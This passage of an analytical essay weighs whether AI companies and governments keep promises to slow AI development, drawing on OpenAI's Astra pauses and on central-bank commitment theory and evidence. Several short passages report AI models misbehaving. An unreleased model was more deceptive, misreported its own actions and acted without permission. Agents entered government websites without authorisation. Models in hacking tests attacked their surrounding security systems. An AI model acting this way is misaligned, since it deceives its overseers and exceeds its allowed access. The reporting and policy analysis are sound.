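The researchers also found that most companies had no usable trigger for stopping. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on numerical thresholds, and many relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. Most frameworks also did not make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it. Under such a framework, nobody can establish that a company was due to stop, so it is hard to show that the company broke its promise.

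The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that writes little would score badly, while a careless one could score better than it deserves by writing well. The researchers checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and deliberately made their benchmark more demanding than current practice. SaferAI had also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. These limitations do little to excuse the weak triggers, because checking whether a document contains a number takes little judgment.

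Companies clearly broke a few of their promises. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks. Twelve did, but the researchers list six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu. The AI company xAI had committed to sharing test results, but it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that would have reported them. xAI had also set specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds, and the final framework, published in August 2025, omitted them. The draft was not binding, but thresholds would be of little use in a slowdown if a company could remove them a month after its model exceeded them.

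California has since given companies' frameworks some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write them vaguely.

### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

In August 2026, a real case came up under OpenAI's stop rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold in three areas, including cybersecurity. A model reaches the cybersecurity threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

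On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a second reason to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller-scale training continued.

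On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier. If the duty to halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, the smaller-scale training may have breached it. If the duty began on 1 September, it required no halt, because OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient that same day. The framework does not specify which date counts, and OpenAI was the only judge.

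OpenAI supported its claim with test results. It gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent. But OpenAI had not published a minimum refusal rate beforehand, so although outsiders can see that Astra improved, they can't tell whether it passed.

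The episode counts against the claim that no company can slow down alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down at the time. Anthropic's models had also given cause for concern. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites 19 unauthorised actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in tests of both companies' models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI slowed anyway, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of that cost was modest. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI roughly kept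 its promise for a few weeks, according to its own interpretation of the terms.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Within days, on 28 September, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

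The test results are public only in outline. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Jain told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

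OpenAI has not published the bar. It is also unclear who made the final decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group issued a recommendation, and whether the board's committee took part. The 2025 framework has no numerical standard for honesty and treats deception mainly as a threat to other safeguards. Managers may have applied a strict internal rule, or they may have looked at the results and decided that the model was not good enough, in which case they were not acting on an earlier promise.

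OpenAI may have given up fairly little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, followed by two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. Customers therefore already had a recent model that behaved better. Computing power was also scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save capacity. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. None of this proves that OpenAI had an ulterior motive, but it makes the case a weak test of what the company would give up for safety.

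Shelving a release also differs from slowing development. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that customers can't use may still run inside the company, and the Hugging Face break-in came mainly from such a model. The decision to shelve this one product was justified on the evidence available, but OpenAI didn't make a great sacrifice to keep a promise, and the decision didn't slow frontier development.

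*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials approved access customer by customer during the earlier delay to GPT-5.6. That delay is weak evidence of whether companies keep promises, because the US government requested it.

### The European Union moves its own deadlines

Legislators have also revised their commitments. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed new dates in 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI built into products that already fall under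 EU safety rules.

The Commission's main practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. That makes the delay partly a justified revision, because a duty protects few people if nobody knows how to fulfil it. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European business, which is closer to a change of goal. The delay also rewarded companies that had not prepared. If companies expect another delay, they will prepare less, and their unreadiness will again be a reason to postpone.

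The case is only indirectly relevant to a slowdown, because the postponed duties govern particular uses of AI and would not have halted the training of any model. The postponement did not change the separate duties for general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025.

### How much a handful of cases can show

These cases can't show how often AI promises fail. Most come from two companies that watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. The known cases are also skewed toward those that attract publicity. Companies have good reason to announce that they are holding back a model, but not that they have passed their own threshold. Journalists will report a famous pledge that disappears, but probably not a modest one that a company keeps. The Seoul list is less selective because it includes the companies that did nothing, but it shows only whether each company published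 a document.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. OpenAI's pause in August shows that a leading company can slow part of its work while a close rival carries on. Anthropic's revision shows that a company can withdraw a prominent commitment before outsiders can determine whether it already required the company to act.

A real test of a promise to stop would need a threshold published in advance, an outsider to certify that a model had crossed it, and a large loss from stopping while rivals carried on. No case so far has met all three conditions. OpenAI's August pause came closest, but the company did the certifying itself and resumed full-scale training within weeks.

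## Choosing a way to bind the decision: rules, cautious officials, contracts and overrides

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own promise and decided what it required when the time came. Monetary economists have studied four ways to take such a decision away from whoever will be tempted to break the promise. A government can fix the response by law, appoint an official who is more cautious than the public, penalise the official for missing a target, or keep the power to overrule the official at some loss to itself. All four can be compared in one small model.

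### The model

Society's loss in any year is

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

where π is inflation, y is output measured from its normal level, and k is the higher output that people would like. The weight λ does the same job as μ in the model that Debelle and Fischer used. Output follows

y = π − πᵉ + ε

so it rises when inflation is higher than people expected (πᵉ) or when a favourable shock (ε) arrives. The shock comes after people have formed their expectations and before the policymaker acts.

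A policymaker with full discretion takes πᵉ and ε as given and chooses the inflation rate that makes L smallest. This requires π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0. Shocks average zero and people can work through the same equation, so they expect inflation of λk. Putting that back in gives

π = λk − λε/(1 + λ)

The first term, λk, is the inflation bias that comes from time inconsistency. It does no good because everyone expects it. The second term is useful because it lets inflation absorb part of a shock and leaves output at ε/(1 + λ) instead of ε.

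Suppose λ = 1 and k = 2. Eight years in ten have no shock, one has a bad shock of −5, and one has a good shock of +5. Under discretion, inflation is 2 in an ordinary year. In a bad year, inflation is 4.5 and output falls 2.5 below normal. The average loss is 5.25. Wanting more output than the economy can sustain accounts for 2 of that loss, and none of the four devices can remove this part.

In an AI slowdown, the bias corresponds to the gain from continuing after a rival has relied on a promise to stop. The shock corresponds to an unforeseen emergency, such as a wave of cyberattacks that only the next model could stop. Nobody has estimated equations like these for AI, so the numbers are useful for finding where each device is weak, but not for estimating how much it would achieve.

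### A fixed rule

If the law requires zero inflation and people believe it, the bias disappears, but in a bad year output falls by the full 5. The average loss is 4.5, which is lower than under discretion in this example only because large shocks are fairly rare. If they came in four years out of ten, the average yearly loss would be 7 under the rule and 6.5 under discretion.

A rule that prescribed the right response to every shock would do better than either. Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* explained why legislators are unlikely to write one. They can't foresee every kind of shock. In 1960, for example, they would have had little idea how to respond to an oil shock. A vague emergency clause invites abuse, and a long list of precise exceptions becomes so complicated that only the government finds it worthwhile to check compliance. Even an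 exception for war leaves open what counts as a war and what policy should follow it.

The AI counterpart is an automatic pause set by law, such as a ban on larger training runs that takes effect as soon as evaluators certify that a model has reached the threshold. Outsiders could easily check whether the country had kept its promise, which they could rarely do with the companies' promises.

The drawback is that AI brings many surprises, and legislators writing the law today would have to anticipate leaked test tasks, new training methods and the behaviour of hostile states. Rogoff also warned that limiting one harmful policy can push a government towards another, such as higher tariffs if it can no longer raise money through inflation. A law that limited only the size of training runs would similarly encourage developers to improve their models in other ways.

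### A cautious official

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. The banker has full discretion but uses a smaller λ. If λ is ¼ instead of 1, the banker sets π = 0.5 − 0.2ε, and the bias falls from 2 to 0.5. In a bad year inflation is 1.5 and output falls by 4, so the banker cushions the shock less than the public would like. The average loss is 3.83.

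A banker can be too cautious. One who gave output no weight would behave like the fixed rule and bring the loss back to 4.5. With these numbers, the best weight on output is about a third. Rogoff proved more generally that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

An AI operator chosen for caution would care less about lost progress than the public does. It would ordinarily order the slowdown once the threshold was reached, and would make an exception only in an emergency more serious than most people would require. The government would probably complain. In Rogoff's account, Congress complains that the conservative central banker keeps interest rates too high but reappoints the banker anyway, because next year's expectations depend on the reappointment.

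The government has to know the preferences of the banker it appoints, and critics of Rogoff's idea objected that nobody can be sure of them. Rogoff replied that a candidate's career, friends and past statements give some indication. Muscatelli, an economist at the University of Glasgow, found that uncertainty about the central bank's preferences can make plain discretion better than delegation. The problem is likely to be worse for AI. Central bankers reveal over long careers how they weigh inflation against jobs, but hardly anyone has had to decide whether to stop a frontier developer.

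A cautious official should not choose the target. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, reports that a central banker who may choose the measure of his or her own performance would end up giving no weight to unemployment, however much society cares about it. Society gains by appointing someone more conservative than itself, but that banker would then gain by handing policy to someone more conservative still, and so on. An AI operator that wrote its own mandate might similarly settle on preventing every incident, no matter how much progress was lost.

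It is also unclear whether politicians would appoint such a person. *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* (Dziuda and Pflueger, 2026) shows that a government that cares only about re-election may want a stricter banker than society needs. Voters compare an incumbent whose competence they can judge with an unknown challenger. A strict central bank limits the inflation that a mediocre incumbent would cause, but it won't cushion the economy if the challenger turns out to be bad, so the incumbent looks safer. Across 20 developed countries from 1980 to 1998, incumbents were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be re-elected under a price-stability mandate that was one standard deviation stronger, although this is only a correlation.

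The same government also wants looser policy just before an election. President Reagan publicly supported Paul Volcker, a Federal Reserve chairman famous for fighting inflation, and reappointed him in 1983, but Reagan's team had pressed Volcker at least once not to raise interest rates before the 1982 midterm elections. A politician who appoints a cautious AI operator might well put similar pressure on that operator before an election. But the electoral reason for appointing a cautious official applies only to monetary policy, because it depends on voters judging a government by unemployment.

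A committee can make a decision depend less on one person's preferences. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) models a committee whose two members serve overlapping terms and publish their votes. Some members always vote for zero inflation. Others would like to create surprise inflation, but when they are new they often vote for zero too, because a tough reputation makes a later surprise more effective. When a large shock arrives, they vote to respond to it because doing so is worth more to them than their reputation. The committee therefore tends to keep inflation low in normal times and react in a crisis, without anyone overruling it. But members build these reputations by voting regularly, and an AI operator that voted on a slowdown once in several years would give new members little opportunity to do so.

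### A contract

In the contract that Walsh proposed, the central bank keeps society's own λ but pays a penalty for each unit of inflation. The right penalty is λk, which is 2 here. The bank now chooses π so that π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) + λk = 0. The two λk terms cancel, people expect zero inflation, and the result is

π = −λε/(1 + λ)

In an ordinary year inflation is zero. In a bad year it is 2.5, and output falls by 2.5, as it does under discretion. The average loss is 3.25, the lowest of any of these devices. A bank with discretion underestimates the harm from inflation, and the penalty adds exactly the missing part without anyone having to tell the bank how to respond to shocks.

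The result depends on the bank weighing inflation against output as society does. If the banker is already more cautious about inflation than society is, adding a penalty would make policy too strict. The result also depends on the economy being as simple as the model. Walsh warns that in more realistic settings the right penalty probably changes with circumstances.

The AI counterpart is an operator that is penalised for missing its mandate. In the earlier example, where a country's rival had shelved its programme, stopping meant a loss of 5 for the country. An operator that shared the country's wishes would carry on, but a penalty of 6 for carrying on would make it stop. If an emergency raised the loss from stopping to 12, the operator would accept the penalty and carry on. Unlike an automatic pause, the penalty lets the operator use its judgment.

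It is hard to decide what the contract should penalise, because nobody can observe the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose the legislature tolerates a risk of one in ten thousand a year and the operator carelessly allows one in a thousand. The operator would still have about a 99 percent chance of serving ten years without a catastrophe, and cutting an official's pay after one would achieve little. The legislature could instead penalise any failure to order a slowdown within a week of certification, but the contract would then penalise a decision rather than an outcome, which would make it close to a fixed rule with a fine attached.

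Where performance is hard to measure, Walsh recommends milder incentives, such as public targets that people can judge the bank against. This seems right for AI, though milder incentives lack much of what made the contract the best of the four options in theory.

### New Zealand's agreement

New Zealand came closest to trying such a contract. Its Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made price stability the central bank's main objective and required the finance minister and the bank's Governor to agree publicly on a target. Walsh describes the resulting Policy Targets Agreement as something like an employment contract. The Governor alone was responsible for monetary policy and could lose the job for missing the target.

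The first agreement, which the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990) printed in March 1990, asked for annual inflation of 0 to 2 percent by December 1992. It also went into some detail about what should happen if circumstances changed:

- The consumer price index included house purchases and mortgage costs, which made it a poor measure for this purpose. The Bank had to publish an alternative index that reputable outsiders could verify. If the two differed by half a percentage point, the Governor could renegotiate the target.
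- A change in sales tax, a large change in import or export prices, a natural disaster or a major loss of livestock to disease could also lead to a new target. In most of these cases the Bank estimated the effect on prices and the two sides had 30 days to set the new target.
- The new target could allow for the direct effect of the event on prices but not for any later round of price and wage rises.
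- Wage or profit increases inconsistent with the target were not grounds for automatic renegotiation.

An AI agreement could borrow this method. It could specify in advance how many leaked test tasks would justify a new test, and how long the parties would have to agree on a new threshold. It could also state that lost revenue or a falling share price would never count as a reason. This would address part of Rogoff's concern about vague exceptions, although a livestock epidemic is much easier to recognise than a dangerous advance by a rival state.

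The agreement also had a weakness that matters for AI. In 1995 the Reserve Bank forecast that consumer prices would rise by more than 3 percent, but argued that underlying inflation, by its own measure, would peak at 1.9 percent, just inside the target range. Walsh took this as a sign that the Bank could get around the careful arrangements for holding it to account. In 1996 the target became 0 to 3 percent to allow more flexibility, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*. Don Brash, the Governor who had signed the first agreement, stayed in office until 2002.

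The Bank's argument may have been honest, because the agreement itself stated that the index was flawed. But an operator that can be dismissed over a number should not have the final say on how that number is calculated.

### An override that costs something

The economist Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that a government appoint a conservative central banker and keep the power to overrule the banker at a known penalty. In this example, the government appoints the banker with a weight of ¼, and overruling the banker adds 1 to the government's loss.

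In an ordinary year, people expect inflation of about 0.66 and the banker sets it at 0.53. The government would prefer 1.33, but it would gain only 0.64 by overruling the banker, so it does nothing. In a bad year, the banker would prefer inflation of 1.53 and the government 3.83, so overruling would gain the government 5.28. The banker anticipates this and raises inflation to 2.83, where the government would gain exactly 1 by overruling, which is not enough to give it a reason to act. Output falls by 2.83, instead of 4 under the same banker without an override. The average loss drops from 3.83 to 3.68, and the government never has to use the override.

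If the penalty for overruling were only 0.25, the government could threaten to overrule even in ordinary years. Expected inflation would rise to 1.2 and the average loss to 4.06, so an override with such a small penalty is worse here than no override.

Mihov and Sibert doubt that governments can get this right. Lohmann's strongest results require a government that can precisely choose the banker's preferences and the penalty for overruling the banker. People must also believe that the government will intervene in a crisis and stay out otherwise. In practice, laws describe the crisis in words. People are unlikely to agree on what counts as the "extreme economic circumstances" in which the British Treasury may give the Bank of England instructions, and a government can exploit that uncertainty.

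Making an override burdensome can discourage governments from intervening over small matters, even if nobody has defined what counts as a large one. Under New Zealand's agreement, a formal override order cancelled the existing targets and the two sides had 30 days to replace them, so the government could not set the targets aside without saying what it wanted instead. A British panel recommended in 1993 that only an Act of Parliament "of limited duration" should be able to override the Bank of England's goal.

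The law could let the government cancel or postpone the operator's AI slowdown order if the government published its reasons and won a vote in the legislature within a month. Even if the government never used this power, the operator would have to think about what the government would tolerate in an emergency.

Overriding would have to do the government real political harm, though. A government could avoid most of that harm by claiming that national security prevented it from publishing its reasons. Publishing would also do it little harm if voters were on its side. President Trump openly rejected a slowdown in September 2026, so having to announce an override would hardly have deterred him. With a government like that, having to win a legislative vote probably matters more than having to publish.

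### Does delegation only move the problem?

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that if a government can't be trusted to keep inflation low, there is no reason to trust it to enforce a contract requiring the central bank to do so. Contracts do not overcome the problem, he wrote, "they merely relocate it". The same objection applies to all of these devices.

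The last column of the table shows how strong the pressure would be in this example. It gives the amount by which the government could reduce its loss in a bad year if it abandoned the arrangement and set inflation itself after people had formed their expectations.

| Arrangement | Inflation, ordinary year | Inflation, bad year | Output, bad year | Average loss | Gain from abandoning it in a bad year |
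|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 | 5.25 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | −5 | 4.50 | 12.25 |
| Cautious official | 0.5 | 1.5 | −4 | 3.83 | 5.06 |
| Cautious official with override | 0.53 | 2.83 | −2.83 | 3.68 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 3.25 | 1.00 |

The average losses assume that the arrangement survives, and the fixed rule is the least likely to survive a bad year. An automatic AI pause would have the same weakness, because a legislature would have the most to gain from repealing it during a serious emergency. The contract requires a smaller sacrifice from the government in a bad year, but the government would gain 1 by waiving the penalty in any year. If the government can waive it without consequence, nobody will find the contract credible.

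Defenders of delegation answer that changing an institution does take some effort. Walsh argues that governments find it harder to rewrite a central bank's legal objective than to change a policy, especially if the law requires a supermajority or a public announcement. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, likewise argue that the political institutions of Western democracies make credible delegation possible, and cite the European Central Bank as an example.

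Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, tested this reply by adding a cost of changing the banker's contract, and the result gave McCallum some support. Rotondi (2000), in a paper with the same title, gives a formula for inflation which, with the values used here and no shocks, is 2/(1 + 4φ), where φ is the weight of that cost. A weight of 1 cuts inflation from 2 to 0.4 and a weight of 5 cuts it to about 0.1, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

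Jensen also found that delegation can weaken the effect of reputation, because it makes the outcome after a broken promise less bad and so gives the government less to fear from breaking one. With the one-period punishment that Barro and Gordon assumed, a government that does not delegate keeps a promise of zero inflation if it values the next period at least half as much as this one. With delegation and a weight of 1, it must value the next period at least 0.83 times as much.

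Rotondi objected that Jensen had left out the central banker's own reputation. A banker who expects to stay in office can announce a target and build a record of meeting it. The government then gains less from changing the contract, so the contract can hold even if changing it is not enormously costly. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* also concludes that delegation does more than relocate the problem. When sacking a banker is costly, suitable contracts can sustain zero inflation in some economies where the government cares too little about the future to achieve it alone.

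McCallum later gave a different reason for worrying about politicians. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, McCallum (2010) argues that a policy's real effects and its effects on prices appear after different delays, which biases an impatient policymaker towards inflation. An AI developer's new products may likewise bring benefits well before their dangers become clear. If impatience is the main problem, an operator with a long term of office could help even without special power to bind the government.

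New Zealand's history supports both sides. Its central bank received a high degree of formal independence in 1933, but according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, later laws changed this and added goals such as production, trade and employment. The 1989 Act was meant to bind future governments. Politicians still added an employment objective in 2018 and removed it in December 2023, but they had to do so openly, by amending the law, and they kept an inflation target throughout.

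A delay may be enough to bind a decision if it lasts as long as other people need to adjust. Rogoff argued that an independent central bank can be useful even if the legislature can later abolish it, provided that abolishing it takes long enough for people to rewrite their wage contracts. He also thought that someone in the legislature has to want the delay, because if every legislator wanted to abolish the bank, nobody would use the legislature's procedures to stall.

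The same test applies to the country that promises to stop at 80 tasks. If its rival would need a year to rebuild the programme it shelved, a law that takes three months to repeal leaves the rival exposed for the remaining nine months. The rival would be safer if repeal needed a supermajority that the government was unlikely to get within the year, or if the rival could rebuild its own programme within three months.

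## Weighing the evidence that independent central banks made promises credible

Evidence can partly answer whether a government can bind itself by delegating, and central banks provide far more cases than AI companies do. Since the 1980s, economists have scored central banks for independence and found that, among rich countries, those with higher scores usually had lower inflation. It is harder to show that independence caused the lower inflation, or that it did so by making people believe the bank's promises.

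### Independence and inflation across countries

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), one of the most influential comparisons, covered 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. It scored each central bank's independence from 1 to 4 by combining earlier indexes of matters such as who appoints the board and whether the bank must lend to the government. Countries with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation. Their growth, unemployment and real interest rates were much like those of other countries, so independence seemed to reduce inflation without harming the rest of the economy.

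The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007), a review for the US Congress, gives two reasons why that comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Alesina and Summers plotted independence against each outcome without controlling for anything else. They also combined data from two very different periods. Until the early 1970s, most of these countries had fixed exchange rates, which left their central banks little control over inflation regardless of their legal independence.

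*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covers 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. It scores each central bank's charter from 0 to 1 on 16 legal points, including the governor's term, the bank's objectives and the limits on its lending to the government. It also records how often the governor changed. In the 21 industrial countries, more legal independence was associated with lower inflation. Belgium's charter scored 0.17 in the 1980s and Germany's scored 0.69. The paper estimates that a gap of that size corresponds to a difference in inflation of about 3 percentage points.

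In the 51 developing countries, the central bank's charter made no detectable difference to inflation, but the turnover of governors did. The estimate implies that if a country that replaces its governor every five years has 10 percent inflation, a similar country that replaces its governor every two years would have about 21 percent.

The two measures disagree because governments do not always follow the law. Argentina's charter gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and governors lasted about 13 months on average. The charter scored 0.40 in the 1980s, almost the same as the Dutch one, while Argentina had some of the highest inflation in the world. In industrial countries, governors changed too rarely for turnover to be very informative. A long stay in office can also mean the governor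 does what the government wants. Cukierman and colleagues suspected this in Iceland, which had the lowest turnover of any industrial country and the highest inflation.

In the industrial countries, legal limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result, and the rules on appointments, policymaking and objectives added nothing significant. Debelle and Fischer similarly found that, in 17 industrial countries, inflation was lower where the bank could set its own interest rate and did not have to finance the government. Appointment rules made no clear difference, and a legal goal of price stability was clearly significant only when tested alone. The evidence is therefore strongest that inflation stays lower when a government cannot pay its bills by having the central bank create money, and weaker for independence in general.

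Later studies linked central bank independence to lower inflation less consistently than early ones did. According to the Congressional Research Service, 15 of the 17 studies in a 1996 survey found that independence lowered inflation. A 2001 survey by Berger, de Haan and Eijffinger added 30 more studies, of which 15 confirmed the link and eight found none or attributed it to a third factor. Berger and his colleagues still called the relationship "quite robust".

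Counting studies gives weak ones as much influence as strong ones, and journals may prefer to publish positive results. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) addressed both problems with a statistical analysis of the results of 59 studies. It found significant publication bias, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation. Another version of its abstract reports the effect for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and describes it as sensitive to the index used and the period studied.

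### Lower inflation, but no cheaper

The output a country loses when its central bank brings inflation down is a better test of whether people believed the bank than low inflation alone. If workers and firms believe a bank's announcement that inflation will fall, they settle for smaller wage and price rises straight away, so the bank should be able to reduce inflation with little loss of output.

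Debelle and Fischer found instead that, across industrial countries, output losses in recessions since the early 1960s were larger where the central bank was more independent. The pattern remained when they allowed for initial inflation and labour market features such as wage flexibility. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, likewise reported that disinflation seemed to cause more unemployment under independent central banks. In a later study described by the Congressional Research Service, Posen found no clear sign that disinflation was faster under independent banks either.

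The bank could still be credible. People who trust it to keep inflation low may sign longer contracts at fixed wages and prices, which then adjust slowly when the bank tightens. Posen tested this too, but the results were inconclusive.

Debelle and Fischer suspected that bond traders trusted Germany's central bank far more than wage negotiators did. They wrote that independent banks "have to prove their toughness repeatedly, by being tough". If so, independence lowered inflation mainly because the banks were willing to cause recessions, as Rogoff's cautious official would be. The operator of an AI brake might still slow development when needed, but a rival deciding whether to shelve a programme would have little reason to trust the operator before seeing it stop somebody.

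### Did independence cause low inflation?

Posen offers the strongest criticism of the cross-country evidence. Inflation hurts some groups more than others, and banks have long been among its best-organised opponents. They know the subject, talk regularly to officials and supply some of the candidates for central bank jobs. Posen argues that where banks have political influence, they obtain both an independent central bank and low inflation. A study that ignores this influence will wrongly attribute the low inflation to the central bank's charter.

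Posen built an index of this opposition to inflation. A country scores one point if its banks may combine at least two of commercial lending, securities and insurance, because such banks share more interests. It scores another if the central bank does not supervise banks, because supervision would give them reasons to quarrel with it, and a third if the country is federal. The index subtracts the chance that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties, since a national lobby has more influence when it has few parties to persuade.

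In 17 industrial countries from 1950 to 1989, a higher score on the index predicted a more independent central bank, and a one-standard-deviation increase went with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. When Posen controlled for the index, legal independence no longer had a significant effect on inflation. The same was true in a sample of 32 countries that excluded periods of very high inflation.

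The index has weaknesses. It measures the structure of banking and politics rather than what bankers lobbied for, and a federal constitution might restrain inflation in other ways. Belgium had the highest score in the 1980s but one of the least independent central banks by law. A bank's charter is also a poor guide to its actual independence, so a regression based on charters could understate the effect of that independence. In Posen's view, a country needs both a bank able to fight inflation and a powerful group that will defend it during the recession that follows.

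Japan is evidence against the view that legal independence is necessary. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* notes that Japan had stable prices until the 1990s, although its central bank was among the least independent in the world by law. Cukierman and colleagues attribute the stable prices to a finance ministry that strongly opposed inflation and had great influence over the bank.

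Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, cast doubt on both explanations. They studied 62 countries from 1973 to 1994 and controlled for openness to trade, political stability, past inflation and the government's need for revenue. With these controls, central bank independence and Posen's measure of financial opposition explained almost none of the differences in inflation. The Congressional Research Service notes that independence still had a large and significant effect in the study's 18 high-income countries. But it also reports that another economist, Fuhrer, found no significant effect on inflation in industrial countries after adding different controls, so even the result for rich countries depends on which controls a study uses.

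High inflation can also reduce a central bank's independence. Cukierman and colleagues found that frequent changes of governor in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted more changes of governor. People blame the bank for inflation, which makes it easier for the government to interfere. This pattern did not appear in the industrial countries.

Later work answers some of these objections. According to the second abstract of *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, simple comparisons of independence and inflation do leave out important factors, but only one control, which combined independence with labour-market characteristics, weakened the estimated effect. Debelle, in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a 2017 speech as deputy governor of Australia's central bank, cites work by Ed Balls and co-authors that extended the 1994 study with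 20 more years of data. Inflation was still lower where central banks had more freedom over their instruments. The extra data make a fluke less likely but can't rule out that some third factor causes both the freedom and the lower inflation.

Studying reforms is more informative because it shows what happened when a country changed its law. Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that central bank reform reduced inflation in countries with intermediate constraints on politicians, but had little or no effect where those constraints were strong or weak. This makes sense if strongly constrained politicians could not have abused monetary policy much anyway, and weakly constrained ones ignored the new law. In countries where reform did reduce inflation, government spending tended to rise. Politicians who could no longer use the central bank may have used spending instead to get what they wanted.

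### What happened when independence changed

When a country makes its central bank independent suddenly, researchers can separate the effect of independence from that of the country's other characteristics. The British government surprised investors in May 1997 by letting the Bank of England set interest rates. Spiegel (1998) compared the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected British government bonds, and the gap between them implied that investors' forecasts of long-run inflation fell by around half a percentage point. The Bank's new committee had not yet met, so investors were responding to the institutional change rather than to the committee's record.

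This is the best evidence that delegation can immediately make a promise more believable. But it is only one event, and it concerns bond traders, the group that Debelle and Fischer already thought was easiest to convince. Debelle cites a longer test, from mid-2010 to mid-2012, when British inflation stayed above target but people did not come to expect permanently higher inflation, and wage rises remained small. Debelle thinks that independence helped, but could not separate its effect from that of the inflation target. The weak labour market after the financial crisis probably also held wages down.

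Attacks on independence also provide evidence. President Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, for easier money before the 1972 election, and did not need to change the law to do so. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2024) collected records of personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials since 1933, and used the Nixon episode to distinguish pressure from ordinary meetings. Drechsel found that such pressure raised prices persistently but did not raise output.

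In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019) studied trading in the minutes around President Trump's tweets criticising the Federal Reserve. On average, traders responded by lowering their forecasts of its interest rate. They evidently expected the pressure to have some effect, even though the tweets did not change the Federal Reserve's legal protection.

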